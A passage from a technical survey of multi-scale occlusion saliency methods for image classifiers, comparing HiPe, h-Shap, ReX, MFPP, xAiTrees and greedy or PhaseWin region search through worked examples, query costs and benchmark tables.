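HiPe can drop a large object even when it matters as much as a small one. For example, a photograph might contain both the fork and the tiny logo, with hiding either one lowering the output by 0.55. After the first round, the logo has a heat of 2.20, so the threshold is 1.10 and the fork just passes with 1.15. After the second round, the logo reaches 4.40 and the threshold 2.20, but the middle of the fork has only 1.55 because the smaller squares hide a smaller share of it. HiPe therefore leaves the fork out of the third round.

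Evidence can also cancel out. Suppose one 28-pixel cell contains a small mark that raises the output by 0.20 and another that lowers it by 0.20. Every first-round square that hides one mark also hides the other, so the output does not change and the cell gets no heat. If there is a fork elsewhere in the photograph, HiPe never tests the cell with the smaller squares that could separate the marks. The sliding patch has the same problem, but a researcher can rerun it with a smaller patch, whereas HiPe uses its coarse result to rule out the finer test.

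If the two marks lie in different cells, some squares hide only one of them. HiPe then adds heat for the mark that supports the class but ignores the rise in output when it hides the other. It treats evidence against the class like empty background, so its heatmap cannot show why a class got a lower score than expected. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that HiPe also misses effects that appear only when two distant objects are hidden together, because it hides only one place at a time.

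HiPe can recover from a round that finds nothing, but not from one that finds one strong object and misses everything else. If no square in the first round lowers the output, the heatmap is still all zeros and the threshold is zero. Every pixel is then at or above the threshold, so HiPe tests all 225 squares of the second grid.

### Other ways to split and stop

The second stopping condition never takes effect with this threshold. The mid-range cannot exceed the highest value in the heatmap, and some square on the next grid always contains the pixel with that value. At least one square therefore always passes, so HiPe continues to the smallest allowed size on every photograph. The amount of computation still varies, because the number of squares in each round does.

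This still improves on a fixed number of masks. Cooper and colleagues criticise earlier methods for using the same amount of computation regardless of how much of the image matters, and they think HiPe is most useful for data too large for those methods. They demonstrate it on a network that outlines immune cells in stained biopsy slides. HiPe also works on text. *Why did ChatGPT say that* describes PIZZA, a tool that uses HiPe to attribute language models' outputs to parts of the prompt.

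Fast Multi-resolution Occlusion (2021) and H²O (2023) also hide parts of an image at more than one scale. Every such method needs a rule for choosing which regions to split and a rule for when to stop, and several rules would avoid some of HiPe's losses.

HiPe could use a fixed threshold on the drop in output. If it split every region whose heat was at least 0.15, the plate would pass with or without the fork, and noise in the fork's score could not remove the spoon. The search could also stop early if no region in a photograph reached 0.15. But the threshold is hard to choose, because raw class scores and probabilities have different scales, and a network with low confidence may have no drop as large as 0.15 anywhere.

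Another option is to limit the number of queries and keep every region on a list. The method would always split the highest-scoring region, and would return to weaker regions once it had finished with the strong ones. In the example, it could examine the fork with 25 and then 81 squares, then do the same for the plate. With the 49 squares of the first round, this comes to 261 queries, about a fifth of the full search. Regions whose evidence cancels out would stay at the bottom of the list, so the method would need a large limit to reach them.

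A user who wants to keep HiPe's threshold can check the discarded area after the map is finished by hiding a few dozen randomly chosen 14-pixel squares in the flat blocks and recording how much the output rises or falls. If the changes are close to zero, small local evidence is probably rare there. If some are large, the coarse squares missed something, and the user can run the finest grid on the whole photograph. This check would still miss evidence that is too spread out for a 14-pixel square to remove.

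## Recursive splitting with Shapley values, responsibility scores and image segments

HiPe's scores depend partly on how concentrated the evidence is, and its threshold depends on a single high score. Other methods that use both large and small regions score or draw them differently. h-Shap calculates each region's fair share of the output, and ReX looks for small sets of rectangles that preserve the model's label. MFPP and xAiTrees replace squares and rectangles with regions that follow the photograph's colours and edges.

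### Shapley values for four quarters

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a photograph, the players are regions and the winnings are the model's output. Imagine starting with every region hidden and revealing them one at a time, in every possible order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when it appears. For region *i* out of *n*,

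φ(*i*) = sum over sets *C* without *i* of [ |*C*|! · (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*C* and *i* visible) − *f*(*C* visible) ].

Here |*C*| is the number of regions in *C*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those regions appear before *i*. The values add up to the difference between the output for the whole photograph and the output with everything hidden, a property called completeness that the sliding patch lacks. A region that never changes the output gets zero, and two regions with the same effect in every combination get equal values.

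An image divided into *n* regions has 2ⁿ combinations of visible and hidden regions. If each pixel is a region, a computer that ran the model a billion times a second would need tens of trillions of years to try every combination for a 10 × 10 image. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) therefore split the image into quarters, which have only 16 combinations, and then split the important quarters again. They call the method Hierarchical Shap, or h-Shap.

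Suppose the fork from the earlier examples is in the top left quarter, the plate is in the top right, and the bottom quarters show only tablecloth, which doesn't affect the output. The 16 queries then give only four different outputs. Three are the same as before, and the fourth, with both objects hidden, is a new number invented for this example.

| Objects visible | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
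| Plate only | 0.25 |
| Fork only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

In half of all orders, the fork appears before the plate and raises the output from 0.05 to 0.70. In the other half, it appears after the plate and raises the output from 0.25 to 0.80. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, 0.65 and 0.55, which is 0.60. The plate gets the average of 0.20 and 0.10, which is 0.15, and the bottom quarters get zero. The values add up to 0.75, which equals 0.80 − 0.05.

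h-Shap next compares each value with a tolerance. It splits every quarter above the tolerance into four smaller parts, hides everything outside that quarter, and calculates new Shapley values. A branch ends when its parts reach a minimum size or when none of them exceeds the tolerance. With a fixed tolerance of 0.10, h-Shap examines both the fork and the plate. If the fork were not in the photograph, the plate's value would be 0.20, so it would pass either way, whereas HiPe dropped the plate because of the fork. Teneggi and colleagues also use a relative tolerance, such as the 70th percentile of all values at the same level. In this example only the fork would pass, so the relative version brings back HiPe's problem.

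h-Shap divides a total of 1 equally among all pixels in the surviving parts and gives every other pixel zero, so the values 0.60 and 0.15 do not appear in the finished heatmap. If the fork and the plate both survive, they look equally important.

### When h-Shap is exact

Equal shares are correct when the model outputs 1 if at least one important region is visible and 0 otherwise (a logical OR). Teneggi and colleagues take this condition from problems such as finding infected cells in a blood sample. If there are *k* important regions, each has a Shapley value of exactly 1/*k*, so a method only has to find them. The condition also makes it safe to skip a quarter with a value of zero, since that quarter cannot contain an important region.

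The number of queries grows slowly with image size when few regions are important. A 256 × 256 image with a minimum region size of 8 × 8 pixels has 1,024 possible regions. h-Shap reaches one important region in five splits, or 80 queries. Ten such regions take at most 800 queries, and doubling the image's width and height adds only one more split for each region. If important regions lie everywhere, h-Shap must make all 341 possible splits, or 5,456 queries.

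The condition fails when a region contains only part of what the network needs. Suppose the fork lies across the centre of the photograph, with a quarter of it in each quarter of the image, and the model outputs 1 if at least half the fork is visible and 0 otherwise. In the first split, all four quarters get a Shapley value of 1/4 and pass. In the next round, h-Shap hides everything outside one quarter, so at most a quarter of the fork is visible. The model therefore always outputs 0, so every branch ends and the heatmap is empty.

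Teneggi and colleagues consider objects that cross the borders a minor limitation, and suggest shifting the grid several times and averaging the maps. Each shift repeats the search, so ten shifts take ten times as many queries. Shifting doesn't help when the minimum region size is too small. In one of their blood images, h-Shap found the infected cell when the smallest regions were slightly smaller than the cell, but the map failed at 5 × 5 pixels because the network could not recognise the cell from so small a piece.

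A second proof covers images whose important pixels are so sparse that a minimum-size region may contain only one. It shows that the similarity between h-Shap's map and the exact map is at least 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of pixels in a minimum-size region. A similarity of 1 means that the maps are proportional. For a 5 × 5 region, the guaranteed similarity is only 0.2, though the actual similarity may be much higher.

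Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three detection tasks that roughly meet the OR condition: a cross among other small shapes, a particular stage of the malaria parasite in blood images of 1,200 × 1,600 pixels, and a green traffic light in street scenes. They compared the saliency maps with the labelled objects, counting both missed pixels and extra ones. h-Shap agreed with the labels better than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times as fast. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and its maps were less accurate.

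The cross test is the best evidence about fidelity. The shapes were placed at random and the network was right on more than 99% of new images, so it had little to rely on except the crosses. The traffic-light network was right about 95% of the time and may have used other parts of the street. If it did, a map that correctly highlighted those parts would be scored as wrong against the labels.

PartitionExplainer, from the SHAP software library, takes more of the surrounding image into account. It is based on Owen values, a variant of Shapley values in which regions outside the current group appear or disappear as whole groups, so it should be able to credit one part of the fork for an effect that requires another part to be visible. On a balanced hierarchy, its running time grows with the square of the number of regions.

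### Responsibility in ReX

Another way to handle a fork that crosses a border is to keep its other pieces visible during the search. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, do this in a tool called ReX. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that is enough for the model to give its original top label when all other pixels are hidden. The set must also be minimal, so that no smaller set inside it would do. A pixel's responsibility is

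1 / (number of pixels in the smallest explanation that contains it),

or zero if no explanation contains it. Calculating this exactly would take far too many queries, so ReX first applies the definition to four rectangles and counts rectangles instead of pixels. If one rectangle is enough by itself, its responsibility is 1. If the model needs two rectangles together, each gets 1/2. (The printed pseudocode counts hidden rectangles instead and would give both of them 1, which contradicts the paper's own example.)

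Responsibility depends only on the top label, so it can differ sharply from a Shapley value. Suppose the top label is "fork" whenever the fork is visible, and something else when only the plate is visible. The fork's rectangle then has a responsibility of 1 and the plate's has a responsibility of 0, even if adding the plate raises the probability of "fork" in every combination.

With its default settings, ReX works like this:

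1. Cut the photograph into four rectangles at random positions.
2. Run the model on the combinations of visible and hidden rectangles, up to 15 queries, and calculate each rectangle's responsibility.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and cut its rectangles into four again. While refining one rectangle, keep the others in the combination visible.
4. Stop when a rectangle contains fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
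5. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
6. Repeat the search from 20 random starting partitions in total and average the results.

A user can also limit the total amount of work. The equal-responsibility rule applies when no combination of smaller parts keeps the label, so all four parts have zero responsibility and further cuts would be pointless. It also applies when only all four parts together keep the label. Each part then gets 1/4, so responsibility again doesn't distinguish them. This second case can arise at the first cut if the object lies in the middle, and a new random partition usually resolves it.

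Like HiPe and h-Shap, ReX relies on the assumption that the most important pixels lie inside the most important large regions. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can fail, especially for adversarial images, but report no failures in practice. Because ReX repeats the search with different random partitions, an object that it misses when one partition splits it badly may be found when another leaves it whole.

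The search can find evidence that a person would not have looked for. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) used ReX's pixel ranking on a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket". Part of the player's shorts was enough to produce the label with a confidence of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for two regions containing parts of the racket. However, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that nearly every altered image ReX makes is out-of-distribution. The label may therefore partly reflect the masking.

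### Averaging away the box edges

A single ReX search produces a map of rectangles with hard edges. The edges fall where the random cuts were made, so another partition would move them. Averaging over searches turns the edges into slopes. In a simplified example, a row of cells has all its evidence in one cell, and each search ends with a box four cells wide that covers it. The box is equally likely to start at any of the four possible positions. The table shows the heat to the right of the evidence, for one search whose box starts at the evidence and for the average of all four positions.

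| Distance from the evidence, in cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over positions | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Averaging spreads heat to the left as well, so the map becomes wider and smoother. Its peak is also more accurate, because it now falls on the cell with the evidence instead of on four equal cells. But the size of the boxes still determines the width of the slope. If the evidence filled four cells and ended abruptly, averaging boxes around it could blur that border too.

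Random sampling makes the slope uneven. At a distance of two cells, half of all boxes cover the cell, but the share in 20 searches is typically off by about 0.11. With 100 searches the typical error falls to 0.05, but this takes five times as much computation. Chockler and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. One search gave a crude map, further searches revealed separate peaks on either side of the person, and after 100 the strongest peak was around the rear tyre.

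For a 224 × 224 photograph, ReX would need seven rounds to get below 10 pixels if each cut produced equal quarters and it followed only one of them. At 15 queries a round, that is 105 queries per search and 2,100 for all 20 searches. Real cuts are uneven, and combinations of several rectangles need more work. The proven upper limit on computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the number of starting partitions. When timed, ReX and LIME took about 4 seconds per map and RISE took about 10.

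To compare heatmaps, Chockler and colleagues revealed pixels from the highest-scored down until the model gave its original label. They recorded the revealed share of the photograph, along with an insertion score divided by the model's confidence in the intact photograph, which can therefore exceed 1. These are the ImageNet results for a ResNet50 network and a vision transformer:

| Method | Share revealed, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Share revealed, transformer | Insertion, transformer |
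|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 |

ReX needed the smallest share in both cases, but its search is designed to do this. On the transformer, LIME had a better insertion score. The results show that ReX ranks pixels efficiently for restoring a label. As with SEAMS, a low score does not mean that a pixel is unimportant.

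*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX for medical images because it gives sufficient sets of pixels directly.

### Random masks over superpixels

Rectangles usually cut through objects and include some background. *MFPP* (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid), by Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), instead hides superpixels, as LIME does. It finds them with SLIC, a common algorithm that starts from evenly spaced centres, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats.

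MFPP runs SLIC five times to divide the photograph into about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 fragments. On a 224 × 224 image, the average fragment shrinks from about 1,000 pixels to 63. MFPP hides random fragments at each scale, then combines all the masks as RISE does. HiPe uses coarse results to choose which fine fragments to test. MFPP does not, so it never rules out a region too early, but it also saves no queries that way. The full method stops after 20,000 masks, and a faster version stops after 4,000.

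Yang and colleagues report these pointing game accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 86.4 | 86.6 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Fast MFPP | 86.1 | 88.7 | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| Full MFPP | 87.0 | 89.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

On VGG16, RISE and fast MFPP both used 4,000 masks, and RISE did slightly better. On ResNet50, fast MFPP used half as many masks as RISE and took half as long, yet it was 2.1 points better on VOC07 and about equal on COCO. Superpixels therefore gave no consistent advantage. Full MFPP did better than RISE throughout but used 2.5 to 5 times as many masks. On ResNet50, full MFPP took 32.6 seconds per VOC07 photograph, compared with 13.5 for RISE and 72.1 for Extremal Perturbation.

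The pointing game also uses only the highest point of a heatmap, so it doesn't measure whether the outlines are right, even though outlines are what superpixels mainly change. Yang and colleagues also tried smoothing the fragments' borders, and accuracy hardly changed until the fragments resembled a grid. Adding more scales improved the results at first, then made them worse.

### Segmentation trees

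MFPP's five sets of fragments are separate, so a small fragment need not fit inside a larger one. In *Reasoning with trees*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024) present a framework called xAiTrees, which builds a hierarchy in which smaller regions do nest inside larger ones. Their algorithm starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the most similar neighbours until one region covers the whole photograph. These merges form a tree, with the photograph at the root and small regions at the ends of the branches.

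The similarity can come from an edge detector designed to match human perception, or from a heatmap that a gradient method computes from the model. With a gradient heatmap, neighbouring pixels with similar scores merge early, even if they belong to different objects. xAiTrees then hides every region above a minimum size, one at a time, and records the change in the output. A balanced tree with 250 smallest regions has 499 regions in total and so needs 499 queries, though an uneven tree can need more.

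Next, the method finds regions that stand out from the larger and smaller regions connected to them in the tree. It measures how much a region stands out by its persistence, the height of its score above the level at which it joins a higher peak. If a fork scores 0.55 and the path through the tree to a region scoring 0.60 passes through a region scoring 0.10, the fork's persistence is 0.45. Finally, the method adds up persistence along each branch, so a small region's total includes the persistence of the larger regions around it. In a photograph of a dog and its owner, this is meant to make the dog's eyes score higher than the owner's eyes if the dog's whole face matters and the owner's face doesn't.

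Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested the marked regions in two ways, by hiding them and by hiding everything else. They also divided the drop in output by the number of hidden pixels. These are the results for VGG-16 on 512 photographs of cats and dogs:

| Method | Class changed with marked regions hidden | Class changed with only marked regions visible | Drop per hidden pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
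| Sliding patch | 5% | 47% | 0.0046 |
| LIME | 7% | 16% | 0.0009 |
| Tree from image edges | 51% | 11% | 0.0002 |
| Tree from Guided Backpropagation | 63% | 4% | 0.0009 |

The trees look much better in the first two columns, but both tests favour larger regions. Hiding more of the photograph makes a change of class more likely, and leaving more visible makes it less likely. The last column suggests that size had a large effect, since hiding the sliding patch's regions lowered the output about 20 times as much per pixel as hiding the edge tree's. On small CIFAR-10 images, both trees beat the sliding patch per pixel, so they may still have some advantage there. A fairer comparison would hide the same number of pixels for every method.

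### When object-shaped regions help

Regions that follow an object are useful when the network relies on that object as a whole. A fork-shaped region hides only the fork, whereas a square over it would also hide some of the tablecloth. A tree can also find broad evidence that HiPe misses. In the earlier example, if one region covers the whole patterned tablecloth, hiding it lowers the output by 0.25.

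Segment outlines can make a heatmap look more precise than the evidence allows. MFPP's smallest fragments and the smallest regions in a recursive-splitting tree each receive nearly uniform heat, which changes suddenly at their borders. If the network uses a fork's tines and a little of the table around them, the heat may still follow the fork's outline because the segments do. Hiding the fork with flat grey also leaves a grey silhouette, so a network that recognises shapes may still recognise the fork.

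Object-like regions work less well for textures and backgrounds when the photograph's colours don't match the patterns the network uses. Chockler and colleagues cite a brain-scan study by Blake and colleagues in which LIME did poorly because its superpixels had no medical meaning. ReX did not have this problem because it doesn't segment the image by colour.

Building the tree from the model's own heatmap is meant to reduce this human influence, and Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that such trees are generally more faithful. However, their best results came from Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the random-weights test, so the regions may reflect edges in the photograph more than what the network learned. The scores still come from querying the network.

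Maps based on the model were not always easier to read. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained three networks on biased photographs, in which all the cats sat on cushions, all the dogs appeared with grids, or all the cats appeared with people. They then asked 34 volunteers what the heatmaps highlighted. In these maps, a region's score was how far hiding it moved the photograph in a ranking of images for the class.

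| Planted bias | Named the bias, edge tree | Named the bias, gradient tree | Named the bias, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats on cushions | 18.8% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Dogs with grids | 46.9% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| Cats with people | 36.4% | 39.4% | 35.3% |

The edge tree did best when the bias was a cushion or a grid, both of which have visible outlines. For the cushions, 87.9% of volunteers thought the gradient tree's maps showed the animal. They may have misread the maps, or the network may have relied on the cats as well, and the study's results don't show which. Even with the edge tree, fewer than half of the volunteers could name any of the biases.

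Researchers are still looking for better units than squares or superpixels. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) estimates contributions for shapes taken from the photograph and records each shape's position, size and type of geometry. To check whether an outline comes from the network or the segmentation, a user can score the same photograph again with randomly placed rectangles of similar size. If saliency still drops near the outline, allowing for the blur the rectangles add, the network probably responds to something there. Saliency that extends well beyond the outline means the segment left out some of the evidence.

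## Greedy search for an ordered set of regions

xAiTrees hides each region alone, and MFPP averages over random combinations. Greedy search instead builds up one combination step by step. It starts with every region hidden and reveals the one that raises a score the most. It then finds the best region to add to the first, and continues until the whole photograph is visible. The result is an order over regions. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to explain image classifiers, and *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that locate objects.

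Write *G*(*S*) for the model's output when only the regions in *S* are visible, and *V* for the set of all regions. Both methods use a two-sided score:

*F*(*S*) = *G*(*S*) + *G*(*V*) − *G*(*V* without *S*).

The first term is high if the chosen regions are enough to produce the output. The other two measure how far the output drops when those regions are hidden. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also rewards confident predictions and stops the search once the chosen regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7.

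In the h-Shap example, the output was 0.05 with neither object visible, 0.25 with only the plate, 0.70 with only the fork and 0.80 with both. Showing the fork first raises the output by 0.65, and hiding it in the full photograph lowers the output by 0.55, so the fork's gain in *F* is 1.20. The plate's gain is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so greedy search picks the fork first.

### The guarantee and its conditions

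A score is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a region never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for every set *A* inside a set *B* and every region *i* outside *B*,

*F*(*A* and *i*) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* and *i*) − *F*(*B*).

If the score is also zero for the empty set and never falls when a region is added, greedy search is guaranteed to pick *k* regions that score at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score for *k* regions.

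The reason comes from comparing greedy search's current set with the best set of *k* regions. Adding the best set's missing regions to the current set would close the gap between the two scores. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from these regions add up to at least that gap, so at least one region would close 1/*k* of it or more. Greedy search picks the region with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/*e*. With five regions, for example, the greedy set reaches at least 67% of the best score.

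Neural networks need not meet these conditions. Covering the tablecloth in the first fork example raised the output, so revealing it can lower the output. Returns can also increase as more regions are revealed. If a network needs any two of three cells to recognise a fork, revealing one cell has no effect until a second is revealed. Greedy search then has no basis for its first choice and may start with the background.

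The two-sided score has a further problem. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *PhaseWin* that it cannot be submodular unless every region contributes a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible. In the fork example, revealing the fork when the plate is already visible raises *F* from 0.35 to 1.55, a gain of 1.20, the same as when the fork comes first. In general, a region adds exactly as much to *F* when revealed first as when revealed last. Submodularity means that this gain cannot rise as more regions become visible, so it has to stay constant. But then the regions don't interact, and a single round of scoring would give the whole order.

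Gu, Zhang and colleagues also plotted two models' output as greedy search revealed one photograph region by region. The curve for Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in words, mostly flattened as it rose, as expected under diminishing returns, but the curve for Florence-2, a general model for images and text, became steeper. Chen, the first author of *Less is More*, is also a joint first author of the paper by Jiao and colleagues. They call the method "submodular-optimization-inspired" and do not rely on a formal guarantee. The case for greedy search therefore rests on experiments.

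### How PhaseWin saves queries

The first step of a greedy search compares *n* regions, the second compares *n* − 1, and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 evaluations. The two-sided score needs two queries for each evaluation, one with the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden, so ordering 50 regions takes 2,550 queries and ordering 100 takes 10,100.

PhaseWin avoids rescoring every region after each choice. It works in phases:

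1. Score every remaining region, accept the best one, and use its gain as a reference.
2. Put regions whose gains are a large enough fraction of the reference on a shortlist. Drop those with almost no gain, and leave the rest for the next phase.
3. Sort the shortlist by the gains from step 1, and rescore only some of the leading candidates before accepting or postponing each one.
4. End the phase when a rescored gain falls too far below the reference, and start again.

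The threshold depends on the single highest gain, as it does in HiPe. But PhaseWin rescores the middle group in the next phase, so a region that looks weak beside the fork can still be selected later. Gu, Zhang and colleagues set the cutoff for dropping regions very low, so PhaseWin rarely drops any.

PhaseWin was tested on ImageNet classification, object detection and image captions. The classification results below come from 5,000 correctly classified photographs per network. CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text, and Qwen2.5-VL is a language model that also accepts images. The caption test covered 275 photographs and used the average probability of selected words as the output.

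| Model and data | Regions | Greedy queries | PhaseWin queries | Greedy insertion | PhaseWin insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 50 | 1,736 | 872 | 0.824 | 0.799 |
| CLIP RN101, ImageNet | 50 | 1,737 | 951 | 0.653 | 0.598 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 50 | 1,744 | 908 | 0.793 | 0.767 |
| Grounding DINO, COCO | 50 | 2,549 | 537 | 0.520 | 0.479 |
| Grounding DINO, COCO | 100 | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.546 | 0.514 |
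| Florence-2, COCO | 50 | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.768 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, COCO captions | 64 | 4,169 | 1,413 | 0.641 | 0.635 |

The ImageNet searches took fewer than 2,550 queries because the segmentation algorithm often produced fewer than 50 regions. PhaseWin cut the number of queries roughly in half on ImageNet and by much more with Grounding DINO, but by only 14% with Florence-2. The small reduction with Florence-2 fits the steepening curve, because a region's earlier gain is a poor predictor of its later gain if the region becomes more useful as others appear.

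Across 27,000 comparisons, greedy search's insertion scores averaged 4.1 points higher than PhaseWin's on a scale of 0 to 100, but the gap varied widely between photographs. About 13% of cases had gaps of more than 10 points, and these accounted for over half of greedy search's total advantage. Gu, Zhang and colleagues attribute these large gaps to segmentations that cut the evidence into too many pieces. Coarser regions closed most of the gap in the three examples they show, which they chose because the gaps were the largest. A user cannot tell from the PhaseWin map whether a photograph has one of these large gaps.

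When Gu, Zhang and colleagues kept PhaseWin's settings fixed, it used 537 queries for 50 regions, 707 for 64 and 1,193 for 100. This growth is close to linear, but their proof of linear growth has a gap. It assumes that regions belong to a fixed number of blocks, such as the parts of an object, and that the first region chosen from each block adds much more to the score than any later one. In a block of two or more regions, this requires each region to add a lot when chosen first and little when chosen last. Under the two-sided score, a region adds the same amount in both positions, so the assumption holds only if every block is a single region. The proven limit on queries then grows quadratically, as greedy search's query count does.

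### Starting from a good set

Greedy search considers one region at a time, so it can miss two regions that matter only together. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose two ways to find a good initial set of regions, and then use greedy search or PhaseWin to order the rest.

CoPAIR merges 64 small regions into 16 larger groups. It tests each group alone, then every pair among the best 14. With the published settings, this takes 16 + 91 = 107 queries. It usually starts from the best pair, or from a single group if adding a second hardly helps.

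TRACE keeps the small regions and searches for the best set of exactly eight. There are about 4.4 billion such sets. TRACE draws 32 sets at random, selects the seven with the highest outputs, and makes the regions in them more likely to appear in the next draw. After five rounds, or at most 160 queries, it returns the best set found.

Both methods then greedily order the regions in the set, keep only as many as they need to reach 80% of the set's score, and return the others to the search. Starting with the kept regions in place means the greedy search takes fewer steps. With 64 regions, a full search takes 64 × 65 = 4,160 queries. If five regions are already in place, the rest takes 59 × 60 = 3,540. The 620 queries saved can go toward finding the starting set.

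On correctly classified ImageNet photographs, Gu, Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Queries, CLIP RN101 | Insertion, CLIP RN101 | Queries, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,080 | 0.668 | 4,080 | 0.841 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,390 | 0.704 | 3,650 | 0.839 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 3,580 | 0.685 | 3,730 | 0.848 |
| PhaseWin | 1,790 | 0.569 | 1,750 | 0.804 |
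| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 1,670 | 0.669 | 1,490 | 0.815 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 1,760 | 0.638 | 1,520 | 0.821 |

Starting from a well-chosen set of regions cut greedy search's queries by only 9% to 17%. The biggest benefit was on CLIP RN101, where CoPAIR followed by PhaseWin matched the full greedy search with about 40% of the queries. On CLIP ViT-L/14, TRACE raised greedy search's insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868. Finding the starting set sometimes took more queries than it saved. For example, when the target was the correct class of misclassified photographs, CoPAIR increased PhaseWin's queries on CLIP RN101 from 1,520 to 1,870.

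A smaller test on 100 photographs suggests that the insertion score does not depend much on which regions come first. Plain greedy search scored 0.839, and greedy search that started from randomly chosen regions scored between 0.825 and 0.827, even though the query counts imply that three or four random regions typically stayed at the front of the order.

### Drawing an order as a map

Making a heatmap requires turning the order into colours. Suppose there are 50 regions, the fork and the plate are one region each, and colour depends only on rank. The fork gets 1.00, the plate gets 0.98, and the pieces of tablecloth get values from 0.96 down to 0.02. The fork and the plate look almost the same, even though the fork's gain was four times the plate's. The tablecloth shows a clear gradient, although none of it affects the output.

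Colouring by gain would show the difference between the fork and the plate. But a region's gain depends on what was visible when the search selected it, so a spoon that duplicates the fork's evidence may get a low value only because it came second. With either colouring, every pixel in a region has the same value, because the method has no information about which part of the fork mattered.

The map consists of flat blocks, about 32 pixels across for 50 regions in a 224-pixel photograph. Blurring makes it look more finely measured than it is. If the first-ranked region borders the last-ranked one, the blurred pixels between them get the same colour as a region ranked about 25th, although the search never tested those pixels separately. The blurred map also no longer matches the recorded outputs, because each output belongs to an exact set of regions. Revealing pixels in the blurred order would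 produce different images, which the search never ran through the model.

Repeating the search with several segmentations and averaging the ranks, as ReX does with its random rectangles, is a better way to soften the hard borders. Five greedy searches over 50 regions would take 12,750 queries. PhaseWin would need about 2,700 at the rate it achieved with Grounding DINO.

### Searching for the test score

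Greedy search picks each region partly by how much revealing it raises the output, which also raises the insertion score. The second half of its selection score does the same for deletion. These methods therefore search for orders that do well on the tests later used to judge them. Gu, Wang and colleagues say this themselves, writing that ordered search "directly optimizes the object that insertion and deletion replay".

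They see this as an advantage. In their view, a heatmap is faithful if revealing the marked regions restores the output and hiding them destroys it. By that definition, the best method searches for such regions directly, and RISE or a gradient map does so only indirectly. Every output along the greedy path is also a real response of the model, so the resulting curve describes the network's actual behavior.

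That argument shows only that the method has found a small set of regions that produces the output. It doesn't show that the rest of the order is accurate, or that the network relied on those regions when given the whole photograph. A high insertion score mainly confirms that the search worked. The comparison also favours greedy search because the test uses the same regions as the search, whereas Gu, Zhang and colleagues had to average the other methods' pixel scores over those regions.

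Their own results also include μ-fidelity, which greedy search does not optimise. It measures how well heatmap scores predict the drop in output when random groups of regions are removed. Greedy search loses its large lead on this test. On CLIP ViT-L/14, it scored 0.174 and a plain gradient map scored 0.188, although the gradient map's insertion score was only 0.440. On CLIP RN101, the optimised-mask method iGOS++ had the lowest insertion score of all the methods and the highest μ-fidelity. The differences in μ-fidelity are small, and the test depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their ranks, while an ordering gives only ranks.

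The starting sets also show that each score depends on what the search rewards. TRACE chooses its set by the output the model produces when the set is visible, without checking the output when it is hidden. Using TRACE before greedy search improved the insertion score on CLIP RN101 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. On ResNet-101, the deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.142.

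A search over partial images may also find combinations that raise the output for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. Gu, Zhang and colleagues ran greedy search on 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified, using the correct class as the target. At the best point along each path, the probability of the correct class averaged 0.74. Hiding distracting objects may have helped the network recognise what was there. But Wagner and colleagues' optimiser also raised the probability of "limousine" in a photograph of a lizard, so a high probability alone doesn't show that hiding those objects helped. Running the same search for classes absent from the photograph would show how much of the rise comes from the search itself.

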